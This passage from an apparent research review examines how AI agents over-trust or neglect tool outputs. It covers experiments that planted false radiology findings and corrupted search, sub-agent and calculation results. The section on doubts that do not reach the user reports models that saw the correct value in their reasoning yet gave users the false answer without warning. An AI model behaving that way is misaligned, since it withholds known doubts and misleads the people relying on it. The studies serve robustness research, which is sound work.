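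Guo and colleagues report that 93.2% of the questions DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved, were also solved without tools. These figures somewhat overstate the overlap, because they count a question if either the same agent with tools forbidden or a separate model trained without tools solved it. According to their detailed results, DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden solved about 85% of the questions it had solved with tools available. Thyme called a tool on fewer than 3% of all questions, so its 96.0% mostly describes answers that involved no tool.

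Solving a question without tools does not prove that a model ignores them either, since it may have used the tool to confirm its answer. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether the results matter. They took DeepEyesV2's finished runs, kept the code it had written, replaced the results with empty ones and had the model answer again. On V\*Bench, it scored 83.8% with empty results and 82.2% with real ones. On MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, its score fell from 52.2% with real results to 48.0% with empty ones, so the results of its calculations did matter there. Scores varied by up to 1.3 points between repeated runs.

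### When tools help more than they harm

Results are more favourable for stronger models. In the tool experiment of Han and colleagues, accuracy rose in all eleven comparisons, by between 0.1 points (GPT-6 Astra) and 8.9 points (Qwen3.8 Flash). However, the tools did not include specialist vision models, and some of the difference may come from the interfaces used for the runs.

Han and colleagues had a language model trace why each answer changed, and experts reviewed the model's findings. The second row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

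| Role of tools in the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 708 | 250 | +458 |
| None identified | 442 | 431 | +11 |
| All changes | 1,150 | 681 | +469 |

Nearly half of the changes had no identified connection to the tools, and these were split almost evenly between new errors and corrections, as random variation between runs would be. Comparing only the two sets of answers would have attributed 681 new errors to tools, but tracing linked only 250 of them to tools. The count by Guo and colleagues did not include such tracing, so its two "right only" rows may also include changes that tools did not cause.

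Han and colleagues classified 247 tool-related errors. They attributed 48% to how the model weighed the evidence, for instance when it trusted search results over the experimental image in the question. Another 25% came from choosing an unsuitable action, 17% from misreading a result, and 11% from calling tools excessively or failing to finish.

The largest group is mostly over-trust, but Han and colleagues could not have found much neglect because they traced only answers whose correctness had changed. If an agent is wrong without a tool and then ignores the tool's correct output, its answer stays wrong, so their analysis excludes it.

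### From a crop to a specialist's verdict

An agent that asks for a crop of a glove and receives a patch of pavement can easily see that something is wrong. If a text reader misreads "13 MAR" on a label as "18 MAR", the agent can't detect the error from the output alone. The ability to notice bad crops will therefore probably carry over to empty or garbled specialist outputs, but much less to plausible false ones. A random crop also accurately shows part of the image, just the wrong part, so it is more like an irrelevant output than a false one.

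A verdict can also answer the question outright, so an agent can copy "no effusion" into its answer without examining the X-ray at all.

An agent needs another source of information to answer without using what its tools return. DeepEyes could ignore its crops because it also had the whole image, from which it answered 83% of the questions correctly. The text-only agent in MultiMedRes got all its information about an X-ray from the specialists, so it could hardly ignore them all and still give a sensible answer. A vision-language model that can process the image itself and has already formed an answer is more likely to ignore specialists.

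Zhou and colleagues had a language model diagnose 9,893 failed runs in which Qwen3-VL-8B had access to their toolkit. In tasks that involved counting and locating objects, wrong tool outputs were the main cause of 75% of the failures. Across the four kinds of task, only 3% to 8% of failures happened because the agent ignored correct outputs or could not use them. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't include cases where the agent ignored a tool's output and still succeeded.

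Agents also seem to adopt false text readily. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 14 models adopted corrupted web search results in 68.0% of cases on average. The false detector message that Liu and colleagues planted had a similarly strong effect. The greater risk is therefore probably over-trust when a tool returns a verdict and neglect when it returns a crop that the agent doesn't need.

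A direct comparison would require running the same agent on the same questions with both kinds of output. Wang and colleagues propose replacements for such a test. For example, a text reader's output could be replaced with text from another part of the image, and a detector's box with a shifted one. They do not claim that their findings about crops hold for these tools.

### Telling over-trust, neglect and sound use apart

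To tell the three patterns apart, a researcher needs to know how the agent answers without the tool, with correct tool output, and with wrong tool output. The table shows each pattern in its pure form.

| Agent | Wrong alone, then given a correct output | Right alone, then given a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trusts its tools | Becomes right | Becomes wrong |
| Neglects its tools | Stays wrong | Stays right |
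| Uses its tools soundly | Becomes right | Stays right |

The first column corresponds to the rate of correction in the earlier formula for the value of a specialist, and the second to the override rate. Over-trust makes both rates high, neglect makes both low, and sound use combines a high rate of correction with a low override rate. DeepEyes would pass a test that plants only false outputs almost perfectly, but such a test measures only the override rate, so it cannot distinguish neglect from good judgement.

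Final accuracy mixes the two columns. Suppose an agent working alone and a specialist are each right on 85% of questions. The agent scores 85% whether it copies every output or ignores them all. If their errors are independent and the agent accepts 70% of the useful corrections and 10% of the harmful ones, it scores about 93%, the same as an agent that copies every output of a specialist with 93% accuracy.

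Researchers also have to confirm that a tool's output reached the agent. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), there were 8 cases out of 15 in which one model called a tool that returned a false finding, and it answered 3 of those 8 wrongly. The model never saw the false finding in the other 7 cases, but counting them as successful resistance would lower its error rate from 37.5% to 20%.

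An agent's own account of its reasoning does not reliably show whether it used a tool's output. DeepEyes claimed to see objects that were not in its crops. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, agents often adopted false outputs, yet some questioned a false output or even stated the correct answer. Changing the output and checking whether the answer changes is more reliable, provided that repeated runs with the same output show how much the answers vary by chance.

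## False findings planted in what the agent is told

Two studies from 2026 gave agents false verdicts instead of false crops. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia gave agents false findings about medical images. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues corrupted the output of three tools, none of which processes images. The two groups got different results on whether the source of a false claim affects how readily an agent accepts it.

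### A radiology finding reversed

Roy and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of clinical questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers kept that answer in the conversation, added a finding that was the opposite of the truth, and had the model answer again. For example, if an image showed fluid around a lung, the planted finding would be that there was none.

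In the tool version of the test, the model could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the false finding as structured data. In the radiologist version, the same finding appeared in the user's message as a quotation from a radiologist. The prompt contained no warning that a finding might be false.

The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, so the rates are override rates.

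| Model | Correct answers at the start | Given up after the tool's finding | Given up after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

Because each model faced both versions of the same questions, Roy and colleagues could use a paired test (McNemar's), which considers only the questions where the two versions had different outcomes. Opus 5 gave up one answer in both versions and kept three in both. It gave up the other nine only for the radiologist, and none only for the tool. If both versions were equally persuasive, each of those nine questions would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all nine falling on the same side is

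2 × (1/2)<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.004

The p-value rises to 0.012 after correction for testing four models. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain: the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 to 69 percentage points. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions and describe the study as a pilot. Two other wordings of the radiologist's sentence lowered Opus 5's count from 10 to as few as 7 of 13, still far above 1.

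Opus 5 resisted the tool's false findings mostly by ignoring the tool, rather than by judging its findings well. It gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. It answered 12 cases correctly with false findings, so it can have answered at most 14 correctly with true ones, compared with 13 without the tool. The stronger models were also no better at reading the images. Without the tool, Haiku 4.5 answered 90% of the questions correctly and Opus 5 answered 72%, yet false findings cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy to 15%.

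### What changed along with the source

The radiologist and tool versions differed in more than the source named for the claim. The tool's finding was a short piece of structured data, while the radiologist's was a sentence in the user's message. In the tool version, the model also had to write a request before it received the finding. A model that accepted the radiologist's finding may have been deferring to an expert, but it may also have been agreeing with the user or responding to the format.

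The model also saw the tool's false finding only if it called the tool, whereas it always saw the radiologist's. Excluding cases where the model never called the tool raises Sonnet 5's override rate to 37.5%, but Opus 5's stays at 7.7%.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge these problems and identify two conditions that would help resolve them: a machine's finding placed in the user's message, and a radiologist's finding returned by a tool. They had expected no difference between the sources because of an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which changed only the label on the advice. It found that wrong advice harmed clinicians' accuracy equally whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

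### False outputs from search, a sub-agent and a code executor

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 14 models, but without vision tools. The agents used web search to answer factual questions, a code executor to do arithmetic, and a second language model (a sub-agent) to summarise documents. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each output with a plausible error, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

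| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The sub-agent is the closest of the three to a specialist vision model. It returns a five-sentence report on a document that the main agent cannot read, much as an X-ray classifier reports on an image that a text-only agent cannot see. Knowing the material seems to have helped, since the adoption rate was 24.0% for papers published before the models' training data ended and 55.4% for newer papers.

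In a harder version of the sub-agent test, agents answered four-option questions about long texts, using a report in which one decisive sentence was false. The adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. Without the report, these agents answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, and guessing would get 25% right. Many of the correct answers that agents abandoned after reading the report were probably guesses or weakly held, so the override rate exaggerates how much knowledge the agents gave up.

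Agents adopted false results most often when they were plausible. With web search, they adopted 68.0% of plausible false answers, compared with 12.6% of those taken from unrelated questions. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of false results with the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. A specialist model's small errors, such as "mild" instead of "moderate", resemble the errors that agents adopted most often.

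Errors also combined across tools. When an agent had to find a fact and then use it in a calculation, its accuracy was above 98% if both tools returned correct outputs and between 20% and 26% if both returned false ones.

Stronger models were also misled in a smaller web search test, with override rates from 33% to 40% across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Sonnet 5's rate was 33%, close to its 37.5% in the radiology test when it had called the tool. Both samples were small, but the results don't suggest that the model handles false tool outputs about images very differently from those about facts.

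### Why the studies differ on the source

Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters how a claim reaches a model. They gave six models the same false content as a tool's output, as information from the user, or as background text under the heading "Context". The table shows how often the models adopted the false content.

| Content | Tool output | From the user | Background text |
|---|---|---|---|
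| Web search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Results of calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Whether search results and reports came from a tool or from the user made little difference. For calculations, models trusted the tool far more than the user. Roy and colleagues found the opposite when the user's message quoted a radiologist.

The results differ partly because the studies varied different things. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user's messages opened with phrases such as "Here's what I found online" and never mentioned an expert. Roy and colleagues changed how the false finding reached the model and added the word "radiologist" at the same time. If models defer to expertise, only Roy and colleagues' test would have shown it.

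Other experiments have changed the stated source of a message while delivering it in the same way. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. When that answer was wrong, the models gave it for 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions if the nine were described as experts, and for 16.0% if they were described as other language models. Friends had about the same influence as language models. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, sent models wrong messages labelled as coming from a "teammate" or an "unverified tool", or with no label, and found no significant difference in how often correct answers changed. Claimed expertise therefore seems to matter more than whether the source is a person or a machine.

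*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models on multiple-choice questions, varying the stated source of a false answer and how it reached the model. False answers from credible sources, such as experts and textbooks, changed the models' answers more often than the user's own opinion did. A false result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but for most models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely reported it. The models were about as likely to adopt the user's false belief when told the user would never see the answer, so a tendency to please the user probably isn't the main cause.

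Opus 5 resisted the radiology tool, but it does not resist all tools. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), the same model had to give the colour code assigned to an item or abstain. It adopted a false code in 57 of 60 trials when the code came from a tool, and in 60 of 60 when it came from ordinary text in the same message. The model had no other information, so using the code it was given was reasonable. In the radiology test, it had the image and its own answer, so it could do without the tool.

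On Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, Opus 5 adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, although in half of the cases the source was right and the model had been wrong. It deferred to the radiologist in 77% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is that the model is more confident in its general knowledge than in its reading of a medical image, but neither study tested this.

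The arithmetic result probably has a simpler cause. Yang and colleagues instructed the agent to use the code executor when it had one, and to solve the problem itself when it had no tools. If they also gave the second instruction when the user supplied the number, as they did in the search test, the model had a reason to do its own calculation and treat the user's number as a check. The results fit this explanation. The six models were right about 86% of the time alone and about 97% of the time when the user gave them the correct number, yet a false number from the user overrode only 0.2% of their correct answers. This is close to sound use, though the same models followed false results from their own tool about 40% of the time.

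Together, these experiments suggest that the expert label accounts for some of the difference in the radiology test, but they don't show how much. A developer who presents a classifier's output as an expert's opinion may make its errors more persuasive.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Agents that adopt a false output sometimes notice that something is wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models gave before their final answers. The two Qwen models provided their full reasoning, while the GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries. The table covers the Qwen runs in which the agent adopted a plausible false output.

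| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, web search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, web search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

The first column may overstate doubt because it includes remarks about rounding, formatting and whether the code ran properly. The second column is more informative. In nearly three-quarters of the arithmetic runs where the smaller Qwen model gave the user the false number, it had the correct one in its reasoning and did not warn the user.

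Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that adopted false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer 30B gave most of these warnings, and the rate for the other models was 1.5%. The required format may have contributed to the low rate, since each response had to end with a short final answer, although the agents could add a warning before it.

The explanations in the radiology test were no more helpful. Roy and colleagues had a language model label them. In ten of eleven combinations of model and condition, it found no mention of a conflict in any answer that had become wrong. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that there was "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation" of the lungs. After it was given the radiologist's false finding, it described the same image as showing "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". To a doctor who read only the second explanation,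 it would look like independent confirmation of the radiologist's view.

Roy and colleagues examined a one-sentence explanation written for the reader, whereas Yang and colleagues could compare the answer with the reasoning behind it. A person who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss any doubts the model expressed in its reasoning.

### Instructions to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to check the tool's output against its own knowledge before answering. "Verify" told it to make one substantially different check if the output conflicted with what it knew. "Disclose" told it to describe any conflicting evidence to the user. Each cell gives how often the agent adopted false outputs, then its accuracy when the outputs were correct.

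| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The search figures slightly overstate the instructions' benefits, because the instructions changed which questions the agents ran searches on. On questions where the agent received a false result both with and without the instruction, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points and "verify" by 4.0.

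"Compare" reduced adoption most for search and the sub-agent, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 4.5 points when the outputs were correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. If *c* is the accuracy lost with correct outputs and *b* is the reduction in adoption with false ones, the instruction helps when the share of false outputs is greater than

*c* / (*b* + *c*)

This is about 31% for the sub-agent (*b* = 9.8, *c* = 4.5) and about 38% for web search. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that every false answer avoided becomes a correct one. On average, then, the instruction would do more harm than good with a tool that is usually right.

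The loss of accuracy in web search came almost entirely from one model, however. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models stayed at about 95% on average. In the runs with false results, Qwen3-30B received the planted answer on only 204 of 418 questions (49%), compared with about 90% under the standard prompt. It had probably stopped searching for many questions and relied on its memory. A developer would need to test the instruction on the model in use.

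"Verify" did not measurably reduce accuracy, and Yang and colleagues consider it the best compromise. Their test may underestimate how well it works, because checking again with the same tool could not reveal the error. They corrupted every relevant set of search results, gave the agent the same false summary each time it asked about a document, and multiplied all the numbers from a calculation by the same factor. The agent could catch an error only by using its own knowledge or working out the answer another way.

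Bronder tested the opposite extreme, giving Opus 5 a second tool that always returned the correct colour code. The model used it in all 144 trials and never adopted a false code. However, the tool was free to use and the task was artificial. A second vision specialist would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because it can be independent of the first but will make its own errors.

In the radiology test, an instruction to verify automated findings against the image lowered the override rate from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 stayed at 7.7%. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Roy and colleagues used the instruction only with false findings, so it is unknown whether it hurts performance when the tool is right.

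The "Disclose" instruction had little effect on adoption and lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.9 points for search and 1.7 for the sub-agent. It was meant to inform the user, but the reported results don't show whether it produced more warnings.

Instructions to resist a source can also make a model less willing to accept good corrections. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, which the instructions did not mention. The same pattern appeared between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time, compared with 78%), and it also adopted a credible source's answer less often (27%, compared with 98%). Gong and colleagues found that simply telling a model to put its own evidence first did not reduce the number of correct answers that wrong messages overturned.

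### Labels for source and reliability

A tool can also return information about how far to trust its output. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and told the agents to consider the labels. Across six models, a "low" label reduced the adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label left it at 74.9%. Numerical scores had less effect, with an adoption rate of 71.5% for a reliability score of 0.10 and 73.7% for a score of 0.95.

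The models did not treat these scores as probabilities. A reliability of 0.10 gives little reason to repeat a result without checking it. Source names had an equally weak effect: the adoption rate was 72.2% with the label "Reuters" and 71.1% with "X". When the models were not told to consider the labels, no label made a statistically significant difference.

Other models do respond to stated reliability. Shapira and colleagues attributed false answers to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and their four models followed it more often as the figure rose. Those models were generally stronger than those given the search labels. The figure also appeared in the same sentence as the answer, whereas the search labels were extra fields in a longer set of results. Either difference could explain the different results.

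Yang and colleagues did not attach the labels to correct results, so they could not measure the harm done by a "low" label on a correct one. Bronder found some evidence that such warnings may do harm. When a tool's record carried ten extra fields, including a note that its content was "unchecked", Opus 5 adopted false codes about as often as before (15 of 24 trials, compared with 14). But when the record was right, it gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 without the extra fields. Its additional abstentions mostly replaced correct answers. The experiment changed many fields at once, so the note may not have caused the drop.

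A label for a vision specialist would be useful only if it reflected measured performance. An X-ray classifier that is unreliable on one finding but excellent on another needs a separate label for each, and the agent has to respond to the difference between the labels.

### Training and steering the model

Yang and colleagues also tried training the models themselves, using web search tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of successful runs. One version used only runs with correct search results, and the other added runs in which a model had resisted false ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same false result and trains the model to prefer the one that resists it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers whether the search results are true or false.

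The table gives the change in percentage points in the adoption rate with false results, then in accuracy with correct ones.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning with examples of resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
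| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models, but the reductions were small, and only Qwen3-30B's was clearly distinguishable from chance. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects, perhaps because its training examples came from Qwen and imitating another model's runs disrupted its own way of using tools. In a separate experiment with the smaller Gemma 4 12B, training the model to match a teacher model's predictions raised adoption by 1.5 to 3.1 points and cut accuracy with correct results from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

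These training runs were small, with 258 examples for the larger fine-tuning run, 327 pairs for DPO and 452 questions for GRPO. They show that brief standard training does not solve the problem, but larger runs might do better. They also used no images, unlike the reinforcement learning that other researchers have used to train agents with visual tools.

Finally, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of false outputs in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier on the activations recorded just after the model received a calculation's result, using only runs in which the model then accepted the result. The classifier separated true results from false ones almost perfectly in all three models. The activations therefore contained information about the error that the models' answers did not reflect.

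The researchers then tried to use this information to steer the model. They calculated the average difference between the activations after false results and after correct ones, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. On 100 new problems, a small multiple lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%, while its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct results dropped to 10%.

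The other models benefited less. The same small amount of steering lowered Gemma 4 31B's adoption rate from 28% to 25%, but its accuracy fell from 17% to 7% with false results and to 99% with correct ones. Steering Gemma in the opposite direction raised its accuracy with false results to as much as 36%, so the direction probably does not simply represent distrust. For GPT-OSS-20B, the small amount lowered adoption from 46% to 42% and accuracy with correct results by one point. Detecting an error in the activations was evidently much easier than getting the model to correct it.

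## Training an agent to judge its specialists

Brief training barely reduced how often agents adopted false web search results. Several groups have had more success training agents that consult vision models. Each agent practises with the specialists it will later use, and rewards for good answers gradually change which replies it relies on.

### Rewarding the agent for trusting the right tool

In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained a chest X-ray agent, TEA-CXA, to choose between two tools that often disagree. The agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model that also receives the X-ray. Its tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are medical vision-language models. The method allows more tools, but training time rises markedly as they are added.

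The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and doesn't use labels showing which tool was right. An attempt earns 1 point for a final answer that exactly matches the correct one, 0.1 for correctly formatted tool calls and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer.

Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows an effusion, and the correct answer is no. Lingshu replies "yes" with a detailed explanation, and MedGemma replies "no" without one. The agent makes eight attempts, giving MedGemma's answer in five and Lingshu's in three. Including the format points, the five right answers earn a reward of 1.2 each and the three wrong ones 0.2. GRPO subtracts the group's average (0.825) from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (0.484), which gives each right attempt a score of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training then makes the agent more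 likely to repeat what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the wrong ones.

If all eight attempts sided with the same tool, they would all earn the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from the question. The prompt therefore tells the agent to pick a tool at random when the replies conflict. Choosing at random also counteracts a preference for whichever tool gives longer explanations. In one case that Huai and colleagues report, an untrained agent followed Lingshu's detailed but wrong reply, while the trained agent followed MedGemma's short, correct one.

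The data were 618 multiple-choice questions from three collections of chest X-rays. The researchers trained on two thirds of the questions, tested on the rest, and rotated the thirds so that every question was used for testing once. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | All | Rad-Restruct | SLAKE | OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 52.4 | 55.7 | 70.7 | 45.5 |
| Same model, trained without tools | 62.8 | 65.2 | 91.9 | 52.6 |
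| MedGemma-4B alone | 66.7 | 60.0 | 78.9 | 64.7 |
| Lingshu-7B alone | 70.2 | 65.2 | 92.7 | 64.5 |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 63.9 |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8 | 69.6 | 95.9 | 67.9 |

Without training, the agent with both tools did slightly worse than Lingshu alone. MedRAX, an earlier chest X-ray agent that relies on descriptions of its tools, scored 69.6% with the same models. After training, the agent beat its better tool by 3.6 points, or 22 questions. That is a modest gain on a small test, and Huai and colleagues do not report how much the gain would vary if they repeated the training.

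### Average reliability or the single case

An agent could achieve this gain by learning that one tool is usually better for a certain type of question, or by learning to recognise when a particular reply is wrong. Huai and colleagues describe the first method, but their figures allow a rough check.

The two tools disagreed on 174 questions where one of them was right. The published percentages imply that Lingshu was right on 98 of these and MedGemma on 76, assuming the tools gave the same answers in the agent's runs as they did alone. The table shows how often different ways of choosing between them would pick the right tool.

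| Choice of tool | Rad-Restruct (26) | SLAKE (29) | OpenI (119) | All (174) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Lingshu | 16 | 23 | 59 | 98 |
| The better tool for each collection | 16 | 23 | 60 | 99 |
| Untrained agent | 15 | 17 | 62 | 94 |
| TEA-CXA | 18 | 26 | 67 | 111 |

Choosing the better tool for each collection would hardly improve on always using Lingshu, which is at least as good almost everywhere. TEA-CXA answered 12 more questions correctly than choosing by collection would have, so it probably learned more than which tool suits each collection, though part of the difference may be chance. It may have learned each tool's strengths on narrower types of question, such as those about location or severity. It may also have compared the replies with the X-ray. The same figures imply that it answered at least nine questions correctly when both tools were wrong, which it could not have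 done just by choosing between them.

Swapping the tools' names while leaving their replies unchanged would help separate these explanations, because an agent that had learned each tool's average reliability would tend to follow the name, while one that judged the individual reply would follow the content. Huai and colleagues did not run such a test.

Judging individual cases could improve accuracy far more. A chooser that always picked the right tool would score 82.5% on these questions, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu alone. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, define this difference as the gap between the best single tool and an "oracle", and train a chest X-ray agent to close it. By choosing better, TEA-CXA recovered 13 of the 76 questions in its gap.

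Gan and colleagues' agent states a probability *p* that a finding is present, and its main reward is

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true level of confidence, so the reward encourages calibration as well as accuracy. The agent also gains 0.1 if it is right when the majority of its tools are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when the majority are right.

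Suppose an effusion is present but two of three tools miss it. An agent that answers 0.7 earns 0.91 plus the bonus of 0.1. If it follows the majority and answers 0.2, it earns 0.36. During training, Gan and colleagues also favour images on which some tools are right and others wrong, so the agent gets little practice with cases where every tool makes the same error. They report average gains of 7.5% in accuracy and 6.8% in F1 across seven datasets.

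### Checking boxes drawn on the image

An agent can judge a specialist's output more directly when the output is drawn on the image. *Train the Agent, Not the Expert* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces VisHarness, an agent that finds, outlines and counts objects with specialist vision models. One specialist returns the centres of objects that match a description, and another returns boxes and masks (exact outlines). Helper tools enlarge the image, split it into patches and merge the results.

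After each call, the agent receives a text reply and a copy of the image with the points, boxes or masks drawn on it. The agent is then prompted to check that the number of objects is plausible, that each point is centred on an object and that each box fits tightly. If something looks wrong, it should try again with different settings or a different approach.

In one example, the task was to outline the cup containing tea leaves. The agent asked for "teacup", saw that the specialist had also marked an empty cup, and asked for "white teacup with handle" instead. The overlap between the marked area and the correct one rose from 44% to 95%. In another example, a detector found no "buckets" in a picture that contained many. The agent asked a different specialist for "each barrel" and got 40 centres, but the first boxes drawn from them each covered several barrels. The agent then changed a setting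 and got almost all the boxes right.

Fan and colleagues selected both examples, and both involve conspicuous errors. They acknowledge that the agent cannot correct an error it does not detect, and that it will probably fail if every suitable specialist fails.

Training had two stages. In the first, the agent learned from 3,033 successful runs by much larger models, which had received detailed instructions on when to doubt each specialist. In the second, it practised with the real specialists on 4,499 tasks using GRPO. The specialists did not change. The first three columns of results are scores out of 100, and the last is the average counting error, where lower is better.

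| Version of the agent | Outlining described objects | Outlining objects it must infer | Detecting small, crowded objects | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with specialists | 26.3 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 16.2 |
| Learned from examples only | 60.9 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| Practice only | 61.9 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| Both | 64.0 | 70.2 | 67.5 | 8.7 |

The large gain over the first row is weak evidence of better error checking, because the untrained agent often returned nothing after failing to call the tool that submits the final result. On the detection task, that tool's share of all calls rose from 8.7% to 33.7% after training. The later gains from practice are much smaller, and they reflect better choices of specialist as well as any improvement in checking.

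None of the ablations removes the checking prompt, so its effect is unknown. Fan and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent could take, and performance levelled off at about six steps for outlining and eight for counting. The extra steps were not necessarily corrections, because agents with fewer steps often failed to finish. In another test, keeping only the latest drawing in the agent's context cut the number of image tokens by about three-quarters and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the agent apparently doesn't need to compare a new drawing with earlier ones.

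The reward for counting may even have weakened the check on positions. If *n* is the true count and *m* the agent's count, it is

5 − 8|*m* − *n*| / *n*

with a minimum of −3. For a photo of six eggs, a count of four earns about 2.3 points and a count of six earns the full 5. An agent that misses one egg and marks a round white lid also counts six, so it earns full marks for two errors that cancel out. Fan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why practice slightly lowered the detection score, from 68.7 to 67.5. Tasks with masks avoid the problem because their reward depends on the overlap with the correct area.

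### Resisting a misleading hint

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to write reports on chest CT scans using ten tools. As in MultiMedRes, the agent's main model processes only text. CT-Chat, a vision-language model for CT, writes a first draft. The agent then works through a checklist of nine areas, such as the airways and the heart, and uses the other tools to confirm or correct the draft.

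To test resistance to misleading cues, the researchers added a false hint, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification," to the request accompanying each of 1,000 scans. RadAgent kept 83.7% of the findings it had originally reported correctly, while CT-Chat alone kept 58.9% of its own.

The difference is large, but without the untrained agent in the comparison, it doesn't isolate the effect of training. The hint also came from the user, so RadAgent could check it with its tools. A false tool output would have corrupted the evidence it used for checking.

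When a hint changed a finding, RadAgent's record of its work included the hint's influence in only 37% of cases, but CT-Chat's output never included it.

The agent is told that tools make mistakes and that it should resolve contradictions by majority agreement. After training, it typically called the draft writer and a disease classifier, then called CT-Chat repeatedly to answer questions. CT-Chat also writes the draft, so much of the agreement is between outputs of the same model.

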